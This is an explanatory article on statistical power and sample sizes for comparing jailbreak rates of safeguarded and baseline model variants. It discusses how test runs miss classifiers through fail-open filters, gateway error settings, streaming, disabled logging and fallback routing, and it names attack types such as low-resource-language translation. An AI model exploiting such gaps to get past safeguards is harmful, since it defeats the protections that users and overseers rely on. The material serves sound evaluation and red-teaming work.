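# Sample sizes for comparing the jailbreak rates of two model variants when some test runs miss the safeguard

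## What is being compared, and how a test run misses its safeguard

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help it should refuse, such as working malware or a recipe for a nerve agent. To find out whether a new safeguard against jailbreaks makes a difference, an evaluator usually takes two variants of a model, identical except that one has the safeguard, and sends both the same set of attack prompts. A person or a second model reads each answer and records whether it gave the harmful help, yes or no. A run is one attack prompt sent once to one variant, together with its score. The jailbreak rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of scored runs in which the model gave the help.

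The runs meant for the variant without the new safeguard form the baseline arm, and the runs meant for the variant with it form the safeguard arm. The baseline model keeps any earlier training and filters and lacks only the new safeguard. In the example used from here on, the baseline arm has a true jailbreak rate of 20%, and the new safeguard lowers it to 10%.

"True" here means the rate that an evaluator would find with unlimited runs. With a limited number, luck gets in. Suppose the safeguard does nothing and both variants have a true rate of 20%. A hundred runs on each could easily give 17 jailbreaks on one side and 24 on the other. A statistical test therefore sets a threshold that the gap must pass before the evaluator declares a difference. The threshold fixes the false alarm rate, which is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none. At the customary 5%, one test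 in twenty of a worthless safeguard will end in a declared difference. The example uses a two-sided test, in which a large enough gap in either direction counts, because a new safeguard can also make things worse. (A classifier that blocks an innocent request raises a false alarm too, but that is a fault of the safeguard and has nothing to do with the statistical kind.)

The opposite error is to fail to detect the effect of a safeguard that works. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. The example sets power at 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the effect of a safeguard that halves the jailbreak rate. With 100 runs in each arm, power would be only about 50%.

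The comparison assumes that the two arms differ in the way the evaluator believes they do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer, because the comparison is between unlike things or the measurement has low validity. The first problem arises when some runs in the safeguard arm never had the safeguard, and it is awkward because the evaluator may not know which runs those are.

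### What can happen to a run

A safeguard can be a system prompt, a classifier or refusal training, and a test run can miss each in a different way. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text, and a test script that leaves it out removes that safeguard from every run. Classifiers are separate models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a service that has both, along with optional classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts. Refusal training changes the model itself, so a run can miss it by accident only if the request reaches the wrong model.

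Whatever the mechanism, a run in the safeguard arm can end in one of these ways:

| Fate of the run | Did the safeguard operate? | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguard holds | Yes | A score of "no jailbreak" |
| The attack beats the safeguard | Yes | A score of "jailbreak" |
| Missed safeguard | No | A score, which may be either |
| Another model answers | As a rule yes, since its block causes the switch | A score that belongs to a different model |
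| Lost run | Perhaps | No usable score |

A run is a miss only if the safeguard never operated on it. If a classifier reads an attack and lets it through, the run is not a miss, although a harmful answer can get out in both cases. The evaluator wants to know how often the classifier fails this way, and excluding those failures would make any safeguard look perfect. A miss carries no information about the safeguard's quality, because it is in effect a baseline run in the safeguard arm.

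The evaluator also cannot find the misses by looking at the jailbreaks. If 20% of attacks succeed against the baseline model, then with typical prompts, 80% of the runs that miss the new safeguard will still end in a refusal and look as if the safeguard had worked.

Clinical trials have the same two problems. Some patients in the drug group never take the drug (noncompliance), and some leave before their outcomes are measured (attrition). A missed safeguard corresponds to noncompliance, and a lost run to attrition. Trials can also have contamination, where patients in the comparison group get the drug anyway. This corresponds to a baseline run that receives the new safeguard by mistake, for example because an engineer switched a classifier on for the whole account.

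The miss share, *d*, is the proportion of runs in the safeguard arm that missed the safeguard, so 200 misses in 1,000 runs make *d* = 0.2. The contamination share, *c*, is the proportion of runs in the baseline arm that got the safeguard anyway.

The analogy with patients is imperfect. Patients often skip pills for reasons related to how ill they are, and trialists expect this to cause problems. Test runs don't make such choices, so an evaluator may assume that every miss is random, but some causes of misses depend on the type of prompt.

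### Why a log of blocks cannot count the misses

Many safeguards leave a record only when they block something. Suppose a classifier's log shows 300 blocks in 1,000 runs. The classifier may have read all 1,000 attacks and blocked 30% of them, or it may have read only 600 and blocked half. The log is the same in both cases, but the miss share is zero in the first and 0.4 in the second, and the second classifier is much better at blocking the attacks it reads. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator needs a record of whether the safeguard operated on each run, especially the runs where it blocked nothing.

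A refusal written by the model itself is no evidence either way about whether the classifier was running. Anthropic lists three forms of refusal that a developer can receive when using Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to the model. A classifier's refusal arrives with a special stop reason, a failed check on the input arrives as an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, such as "I can't help with that."

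The worst case is a miss that also disables the logging. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes one from the company's August 2026 risk report. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, however, no classifier checked the exchanges on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached a reviewer, and dangerous exchanges could only be found afterwards by going back to the raw transcripts.

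Anthropic did that by having another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every human turn from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anyone who treated those red-teaming sessions as a test of the protected system would have been measuring an unprotected one, with a miss share of 100%, and could have mistaken the empty log for a good result.

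This episode led the blogger thezvi to suspect, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that when someone reports getting around the classifiers, there is a good chance that their requests bypassed the classifiers entirely, without their finding a jailbreak that works against them. An evaluator who sees an unexpectedly high jailbreak rate in the safeguard arm therefore has reason to check whether the runs went through the safeguard before concluding that it failed.

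### Filters that fail open and filters that fail closed

A classifier can check a request only if it is running and finishes in time. The system's designers choose what happens when the check fails. A system "fails open" if it lets requests through unchecked in that case, and "fails closed" if it blocks all requests.

Microsoft's filter for its Azure OpenAI service fails open. If the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request, according to Microsoft, "still completes without content filtering". The response has HTTP code 200, which signals success, and the model's answer ends normally. A response that the filter has checked and found harmless also has code 200 and, according to Microsoft, no moderation details. In an unfiltered response, however, the content_filter_results object contains an error with the code content_filter_error and the message "The contents are not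 filtered". An evaluator who checks for that error, as Microsoft advises developers to do, can count each of these misses, but not if the test script saves only the text of each answer.

The same interface can also cause the opposite mistake. When the filter blocks a prompt, the interface returns an HTTP 400 error, which many scripts treat as a technical failure. Depending on how the evaluation tool retries and scores errors, it may then record a successful block as a lost run.

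Some products let the customer choose. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, software that sits between an application and its models and applies checks to what passes. In TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* there are three settings:

| Setting | When the check finds a violation | When the check itself breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
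| Audit | Let through, but log | Let through |

The company recommends starting with Audit, then moving to Enforce But Ignore On Error so that an outage at the check's provider does not take down the customer's application, and reserving Enforce for cases that need strict compliance. That is sensible advice for a shop's chatbot. In a safeguard test, however, Enforce But Ignore On Error, which a cautious customer will probably have in place, makes runs miss the safeguard whenever the provider has an outage.

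In Audit mode, the classifier runs and logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. If the safeguard under test is a filter that blocks attacks, and the safeguard arm is left in Audit by mistake, every run in that arm misses the safeguard even though the log is full of verdicts. The evaluator has to know both that the classifier reached a verdict and that the verdict took effect.

When the check breaks under Enforce, the gateway fails closed, meaning it blocks the request and nobody gets a harmful answer. This protects the user but does not fix the comparison. If these blocks are scored as the safeguard working, an outage improves its record, and a classifier that was down all afternoon would have a jailbreak rate of zero. It seems better to treat such runs as lost, unless the evaluator is testing the whole deployment and regards blocking during an outage as part of it. The evaluator has to decide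 this before seeing the results.

Runs can also miss a safeguard when every component is working. TrueFoundry does not apply output checks to streamed responses, which reach the user in pieces as the model writes them, because these checks need the complete text. Input checks still run. Programmers usually choose streaming for speed or appearance, but this single setting in the test script turns off output checks for every run. This kind of miss is easy to find because it affects all runs alike and the evaluator can see it in the settings. Timeouts cause misses in only some runs, and if long prompts are more likely to time out, those runs are not a random sample.

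### When another model answers

A blocked request can still get an answer. Anthropic's recent Claude models include classifiers that can decline a request, and a developer can have a different Claude model answer instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supports this in Inspect, its tool for running evaluations. According to the tool's documentation page *Fallbacks*, the evaluator names up to three fallback models, a declined request goes to them in order, and Inspect records both the model requested and the model that answered. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer a request sent to Claude Fable 5.

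When the classifier triggers a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the run has not missed the safeguard, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score it. If Opus 4.8 then gives the harmful help, the run counts as a jailbreak in a test of the service as customers use it, which includes the fallback. In a test of whether attackers can get the help from Fable 5, the same run counts as a success for the safeguard, because the request was declined before Opus 4.8 answered. Either scoring rule is defensible, but mixing them within one test is not, and this happens easily when the evaluator keeps only the final text.

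Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a classifier can interrupt an answer midway. On a streamed request, the fallback model then continues from the partial text, so one scored answer contains text from two models. On a request without streaming, the fallback model starts over without seeing the partial text. If the fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the same attack prompt may get an answer when load is light and a refusal when it is heavy. A rate limit or server error on the model originally requested does not trigger the fallback. The developer gets an error instead, and the run may be lost.

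After a conversation has fallen back once, Anthropic sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they too have fallbacks set. The requested model never runs on these turns, so no classifier on it declines them. The response therefore lacks the usual marker of a handoff, and the evaluator has to check the field that names the answering model and the record of attempts. Inspect logs such turns as fallbacks with an empty chain of handoffs. This is harmless enough in an attack that takes several turns, since the safeguard operated earlier in the same run. But Anthropic recognises a conversation by a fingerprint of its content, within the customer's organisation, so a run might go straight to the fallback model because another run with the same opening turns fell back half an hour earlier. The safeguard would then not operate on the later run, and that run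 would count as a miss.

A simpler form of this problem occurs in the Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, switching is on by default in the apps, and after a switch the conversation stays on the fallback model until the user changes it back. If a tester types twenty attack prompts into one conversation and the third sets off the classifier, the tester will be attacking Opus from then on. The app shows a notice and labels each answer with its model, so an attentive tester will see the switch. The API, by default, returns the refusal unless the developer configures a fallback. This makes for a cleaner comparison of two variants and also avoids the inherited routing.

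### Testing through the developer interface

The choice between app and API can also determine whether the safeguard is present at all, and companies have repeatedly cited this as a reason to doubt unflattering tests. The best-documented disputes concern election information rather than jailbreaks, but they have the same structure: a tester measures how often a model gives a bad answer, and the company replies that the test runs never went through the safeguard.

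Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports a test from January 2024. Election officials and other experts put 26 voters' questions to five models through their APIs, and a majority of raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. A spokesperson for Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because of the API. The public, the spokesperson wrote, would use the Meta AI chatbot and not Llama 2, a model for developers. Anthropic said that its safeguard, a pop-up directing people to a voting information site, would not appear through the API. (It had announced the pop-up only after the test, so those runs could not have met it by any route.)

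Proof News then tested this objection by putting six questions to each of four consumer chatbots, as reported in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a government page, and Google's Gemini consistently suggested a Google search. The objection was therefore sound for these two companies, since the API runs had bypassed something that changed the answers. Neither Claude nor ChatGPT directed users to the site its company had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed Claude's feature. Six questions are few, but enough for this purpose. If a redirect operated independently on half of such questions, the probability of seeing none in six would be 1 in 64.

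Safeguards can differ between testers as well as between products, so an evaluator cannot tell from a model's name which safeguards a given account will have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company's generally released models have classifiers on inputs and outputs, while some outside organisations test pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. The company is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than they should have.

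The objection came up again before the American midterm elections of November 2026. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In the October data, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and for Claude one in three were. An Anthropic spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through an API. The nonprofit replied that it had run a separate internal check of Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable.

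That is the right kind of reply, but its strength depends on how many answers the researchers compared. A small comparison has little power and is likely to miss even a sizeable difference between the two routes. If a large comparison found similar error rates, there would still be two possible explanations. The safeguards may have run on both routes, so no test run missed them. Or they may have run only on the web and made little difference to answers about registration deadlines, so the API runs missed them but had about the same error rate. Telling these apart would require a record of whether each safeguard ran on each answer.

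## The sample size when every run goes as intended

Suppose for now that every run in the safeguard arm gets the safeguard, no baseline run does, and every run receives a score. The measured rates then differ from the true ones only by chance, and the number of runs needed is given by the formula clinical trialists use to compare outcomes such as recovery rates in two groups of patients.

### Building the formula

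Score a run 1 if it ends in a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't. When the true rate is p, the variance of one score is p(1−p), which is 0.16 at a rate of 20% and 0.09 at 10%. The measured rate is the average of n scores, so its variance is p(1−p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the distance by which a measured rate typically misses the true one. With 199 runs per arm it is 2.8 percentage points for the baseline arm and 2.1 for the safeguard arm. (This arithmetic treats the runs as unrelated, which they are not if the evaluator sends the same prompt many times.)

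The evaluator wants to estimate the gap between the two rates. Both measured rates vary by chance, and the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances. If p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the safeguard rate, the standard error of the gap is √([p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)]/n), or 3.5 points in the example.

We set the threshold by assuming that the safeguard does nothing. Both arms then share one rate, which we estimate as the average of the two arms' rates, p̄, here 15%. The standard error of the gap is then √(2p̄(1−p̄)/n), or 3.58 points. With enough runs, the measured gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which has 95% of its values within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. A two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 × 3.58, or 7.0 points, in either direction.

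If the safeguard works and the true gap is 10 points, measured gaps scatter around 10, and 80% power means that 80% of them pass the threshold. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. Here that point is 10 − 0.84 × 3.54, or 7.0, the same as the threshold, so 199 runs per arm are just enough. With fewer runs, the threshold would be higher and the scatter wider, and more than a fifth of the measured gaps would fall below it.

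Setting the true gap equal to the sum of the two distances and solving for n gives the general formula:

n per arm = [z(1−α/2)·√(2p̄(1−p̄)) + z(1−β)·√(p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁))]² / (p₀−p₁)²

Here α is the false alarm rate and 1−β is the power. The function z gives the number of standard errors below which the stated share of a bell curve lies: z(0.975) is 1.960 and z(0.80) is 0.842. In the example:

n = (1.960 × 0.505 + 0.842 × 0.500)² / 0.10² = 1.990 / 0.01 ≈ 199

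That makes 398 runs in all. Some calculators use the second square root in both places and give 197 runs per variant instead of 199, a difference too small to matter.

The first term in the brackets depends on the false alarm rate, and the second depends on the power. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the sample size from 199 to 297 runs per arm. Raising the power from 80% to 90% instead increases it to 266. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, would need 157 runs per arm, but it cannot detect a safeguard that raises the jailbreak rate. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested five defences against single-turn attacks on each of six open-weight models, and in 11 of the 30 combinations the defended model had a higher attack success rate than the undefended one. Some of those increases are probably due to chance, but one was from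 24% to 38%, which an evaluator would want to detect.

### How fast the number grows

The gap enters the formula squared, in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs.

| Baseline rate | Safeguard rate | Runs per arm | Expected jailbreaks (baseline, safeguard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 76 | 15 and 4 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 | 40 and 20 |
| 20% | 15% | 906 | 181 and 136 |
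| 20% | 18% | 6,039 | 1,208 and 1,087 |
| 20% | 19% | 24,641 | 4,928 and 4,682 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 | 44 and 22 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 | 46 and 23 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,673 | 47 and 23 |

Detecting a gap of five points takes 906 runs per arm when the baseline rate is 20% but only 435 when it is 10%, because scores vary less when nearly all of them are zero. This helps little in practice, since a safeguard can lower the jailbreak rate by fewer points when the model is already robust.

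In the rows where the safeguard halves the jailbreak rate, the number of runs ranges from 199 to 4,673, but the expected number of baseline jailbreaks stays between 40 and 47. To detect a halving, an evaluator therefore needs a little over 40 successful attacks on the baseline model, however many runs that takes. If the baseline arm of a planned test will probably yield only a dozen jailbreaks, the test is too small to confirm that the safeguard halves the rate.

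### What a fixed number of runs can detect

Often the number of runs comes first, because the prompt set has a certain size or the budget runs out. The evaluator can then solve the same formula for the gap. Since p₁ appears on both sides, this takes a few rounds of trial and error or a line of code, but 2.8 standard errors of the gap is a good first guess (2.8 being 1.96 plus 0.84). From a baseline of 20%, the minimum detectable difference at 80% power is:

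| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable difference | Safeguard must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 points | 2.5% |
| 100 | 13.4 points | 6.6% |
| 250 | 9.0 points | 11.0% |
| 500 | 6.6 points | 13.4% |
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 15.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.2 points | 17.8% |

Much of the field works in the upper rows. According to Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, the commonly used jailbreak datasets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often cut them down, to as few as 40. They calculate that with 75 jailbreaks in 150 runs, the 95% interval for a single model's true rate is about 42% to 58%. Earlier language tests had the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 power analysis of GLUE, a collection of language tests, in which Card and colleagues found many of the test sets too small to distinguish the improvements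 that researchers were reporting.

A small test misleads mostly when it finds "no significant difference". Pratap and colleagues tested a defence called SmoothLLM, which sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. On the model Granite 4.1, it lowered the attack success rate from 56% to 49%, with 100 prompts per arm. They correctly report that the fall was not significant (p ≈ 0.32, meaning that a worthless defence would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time). But if the true rates were 56% and 49%, a test of that size would have had a power of only about 17%. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes 798 runs per arm. The result is compatible with both a useless defence and a modestly useful one, as was almost certain with only 100 prompts per arm.

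The minimum detectable difference is the true gap between the two variants' jailbreak rates that a test can reliably detect, while the significance threshold applies to the measured gap. With 250 runs per arm and rates near 20%, a measured gap of about 7 points is enough for significance, but if the true gap is 7 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. A significant result from an underpowered test also tends to exaggerate the effect, since only the larger measured gaps reach the threshold.

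### When jailbreaks are rare

The derivation used the bell curve twice, and the bell curve describes an average of 0s and 1s well only if there are enough of both. The running example has enough, with 40 and 20 expected jailbreaks. A hundred runs at a true rate of 1% have too few jailbreaks, averaging one and producing none more than a third of the time.

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the usual standard error is zero and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true jailbreak rate could be higher. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use this problem to argue against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that justifies the bell curve. They simulated evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the theorem contained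 it 92.5% of the time, and smaller evaluations did worse. They accept that the theorem works for evaluations with thousands of questions, but decline to name a number below which it fails because that depends too much on the case.

Better intervals exist for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every rate that a normal test would not reject when the standard error is computed from the rate being tested instead of from the data. For no jailbreaks in 100 runs, it extends from 0% to 3.7%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and extends to 3.6%, but it is generally wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval comes from updating a prior belief on the data, usually the belief that all rates from 0% to 100% are equally likely. With that prior, the updated belief after k jailbreaks in n runs is a Beta(1+k, 1+n−k) distribution. For no jailbreaks in 100 runs, its middle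 95% runs from 0.03% to 3.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate and Bayesian ones for comparing two, and provide a few lines of code for each.

When comparing two rates, the choice of method can decide whether the difference counts as significant. Suppose there are five jailbreaks in 100 baseline runs and none in 100 safeguard runs. The ordinary two-proportion test gives p = 0.024, which is significant. Fisher's exact test takes the total of five jailbreaks as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least this unevenly between the arms. It gives p = 0.059, which is not significant. The Agresti–Caffo interval, which *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses for differences between rates in a study of hidden biases in language models, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each arm. It runs from just below zero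 to 9.9 points, so it does not quite rule out "no difference". The Bayesian calculation puts the probability that the safeguard lowers the rate at 98.6%. All four methods are valid. Fisher's test guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but has less power as a result. However, an evaluator who chooses the method after seeing the data can choose whether the result is significant.

The sample size should be calculated for the test that will be used. For Fisher's test, a standard adjustment raises the sample size from 199 to 219 runs per arm in the running example, and from 4,673 to 5,065 per arm when comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%.

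That last comparison matters because a 50% reduction is the one safety reports most commonly claim, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). AdvBench, a widely used public set, has 520 harmful requests. Running each request once through each variant would yield about five jailbreaks at a rate of 1% and two or three at 0.5%. The power of this test is about 15% by the formula and nearer 7% with Fisher's test.

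Showing that a rate is low takes far fewer runs than showing that it has fallen. Kaur calculates that if the true rate were 1%, 299 independent runs would all pass without a jailbreak less than 5% of the time. So 299 runs without a jailbreak are decent evidence that a safeguarded model's rate is below 1%, and AdvBench is large enough to supply that many. But they don't show whether the safeguard lowered the rate, since the baseline model might have produced the same result. Testing that takes more than 9,000 runs across the two arms.

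### Testing many pairs

The comparison so far has involved one safeguard, one baseline and one test, but published comparisons usually involve more of each. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent each of 250 attack prompts once to each of seven open-weight models, and a judge model scored the answers. Jailbreak rates ranged from 17.2% for Llama-3-8B to 62.0% for Mistral-7B. Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 differed significantly at the 5% level, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The paper acknowledges this and justifies it by the exploratory nature of the work.

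If all seven models had been equally vulnerable, 21 tests at 5% would still have produced one false alarm on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each pair must pass at 0.24%. Ordinary two-proportion tests on the published rates give the same 14 significant pairs without the correction and nine with it. Six of the nine involve Mistral-7B, which clearly differs from the other models even without a test. Among the other six models, the correction cuts the significant pairs from eight to three. The smallest gap that remains significant is 12.0 points, and the largest that loses significance is 10.8.

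With 250 runs per arm, a single planned comparison has 88% power to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. If it is one of 21 corrected comparisons, the power drops to 54%, and reaching 80% takes 383 runs per arm, nearly twice the 199 needed for a single comparison. Correcting for more comparisons requires even larger samples. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well language models can stand in for survey respondents, compares 37 models. Correcting for all 666 pairs raises its minimum detectable effect at 100 observations from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and lowering it to 0.28 again would take about three times as many observations.

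An evaluator testing one safeguard can avoid most of the multiple-comparisons problem by naming the main comparison in advance. The problem returns if the overall result shows no clear difference and someone then splits it by attack type or model. In the study by Pratap and colleagues, the rise from 24% to 38% gives p ≈ 0.03 when tested alone, but it was the largest rise among 30 combinations, and a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests would require p below 0.0017. The rise is a good reason to run that combination again with more prompts.

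### The judge's errors

Some false differences remain significant after any correction. Niloy and Rahaman also scored their models' answers with a simple rule, which counted an answer as a jailbreak unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. This rule gave Llama-3-8B a jailbreak rate of 16.8% and its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, a rate of 40.8%. With 250 runs per model, a gap of 24 points is highly significant. The judge model's scores gave rates of 17.2% and 18.4%. The listed phrases used only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the newer model's 102 supposed jailbreaks were refusals written with curly ones.

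The rates in the sample size formula are always rates as judged, so the judge's errors change the number of runs. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge marks as jailbreaks, and specificity (Sp) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the judged rate and the true one, which in these terms is:

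judged rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × true rate + (1 − Sp)

If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, the last term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. What remains is the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. For the running example:

| Judge | Judged rates | Gap | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% and 10% | 10 points | 199 |
| Se 90%, Sp 100% | 18% and 9% | 9 points | 226 |
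| Se 100%, Sp 90% | 28% and 19% | 9 points | 348 |
| Se 90%, Sp 90% | 26% and 18% | 8 points | 420 |

A judge that is right nine times in ten more than doubles the number of runs the test needs. Most of the increase comes from false positives. Failed attacks make up 80% to 90% of the runs, so the judge has many more opportunities to count a failed attack as a jailbreak than to miss a real one, and these false positives add variance to both arms. They dominate at low jailbreak rates, where comparing 1% with 0.5% using the judge in the bottom row takes about 93,000 runs per arm instead of 4,673.

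An evaluator who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for the true rates, a correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. This removes the bias but does not restore the lost power, because it divides both the gap and its standard error by Se + Sp − 1. Se and Sp are themselves estimated from hand-labelled answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a judged rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labelled answers to narrow the interval for a single rate to below ten percentage points, even with unlimited test runs. When Se + Sp − 1 is small, the correction becomes unstable and the intervals can widen sharply (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

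A poor judge can greatly overstate an attack's success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models, with 50 harmful requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Matching against a list of refusal phrases gave it 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), a fine-tuned classifier gave it 94, and a judge model following written criteria gave it 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of eight by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

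If the judge model was right about all 150 cases and phrase matching caught the four successes it found, then phrase matching marked 140 of the 146 failed attacks as jailbreaks, a specificity of 4%. With phrase matching as the judge, the running example would need more than 31,000 runs per arm. This assumption is generous to the judge model, which nobody has checked against human labels in this setting. The judge model also isn't always the strictest of the three methods. It gave an attack based on nested fictional scenes a 37.3% success rate, while the classifier found no successes.

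Evaluators often disagree in this way. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compared two evaluators on the same model answers in Garak, a popular tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and in six of the categories they disagreed on more than half.

Everything in the table above assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both arms. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. Two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But its errors are mostly missed jailbreaks on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, so the measured rates average 46% and 60%. By the sample size formula, an evaluator with 199 runs per arm would have an 80% chance of declaring a difference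 between these two equally vulnerable systems, and more runs would raise that chance.

Safeguard tests can have this problem because a safeguard can change how a model refuses. A new system prompt may produce long, apologetic refusals that restate the request, and a judge may mistake some of these for compliance. The evaluator therefore needs hand-labelled answers from both arms. Reusing one set of labels for both is safe only if the judge errs at the same rates on each, which the evaluator can't assume.

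### Whether the two rates can be compared at all

Even if the judge scores every response correctly, comparing two jailbreak rates may not be meaningful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured rate as an estimate of a probability, which is defined by what counts as success, the population the harmful requests come from, and the conditions the attacker works under. They consider a comparison sound if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the measured rates estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

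Their main example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The older attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and in effect counted as successful if any of them was harmful. In 392 tries, an attack with a 1% chance of working each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The two rates therefore measure different things, and no sample size would make them comparable.

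Harmless requests among the prompts also reduce the test's power. Among 160 "harmful" requests in a large published study, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests on political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. If a tenth of the prompts in the running example are harmless, and both variants rightly answer them but the answers are counted as jailbreaks, the measured rates become 28% and 19%. These are the same rates as with a judge of 90% specificity, and the test needs 348 runs per arm.

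An evaluator who sends the same prompts to two variants under the same settings and scores them the same way meets most of these conditions by design. Shortcuts can break them, and the most attractive is to replace the baseline arm with a published rate. If the baseline were known to be exactly 20%, 108 runs of the safeguarded model would be enough, compared with 398 across both arms. This saving is valid when the reference rate is fixed. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the one-sample version of the formula to test whether a judge changes its verdicts more often than it does on a simple rerun. With the rerun rate fixed at 5%, the test needs about 185 items to detect a rise to 10%, whereas a two-arm comparison of the same rates needs 435 per arm.

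Published jailbreak rates can vary with the test setup. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, while varying details that papers often leave out, such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. With a system prompt, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across configurations that a careful researcher might have chosen. Removing the system prompt lowered it to 47%. If researchers compare their own measured rate with a published one, a ten-point gap could come entirely from such details.

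## How missed safeguards shrink the measured difference

The figure of 199 runs per arm depends on every run in the safeguard arm getting the safeguard. Suppose the arm has 1,000 runs and a miss share of 20%. The safeguard operates on 800 runs, which yield 80 jailbreaks at a rate of 10%. The other 200 are in effect baseline runs and yield 40 jailbreaks at the baseline rate of 20%. The arm's overall jailbreak rate is therefore 120 in 1,000, or 12%, so the evaluator will on average measure a gap of 8 percentage points, although the safeguard lowers the rate by 10 points when it operates.

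The arm's rate is a weighted average of the two true rates:

measured safeguard rate = (1−d)·p₁ + d·p₀

Subtracting this from the baseline rate p₀ leaves:

measured difference = (1−d)·(p₀−p₁)

A miss share of 20% therefore removes 20% of the difference, whatever the two rates are. Statisticians call this dilution. The equations hold for independent misses, meaning that the chance of a miss does not depend on how vulnerable the prompt is or on how much the safeguard would have helped. They also describe an as-assigned analysis, which compares all runs by the arm the evaluator assigned them to, whatever they received. (Clinical trialists call it intention to treat.)

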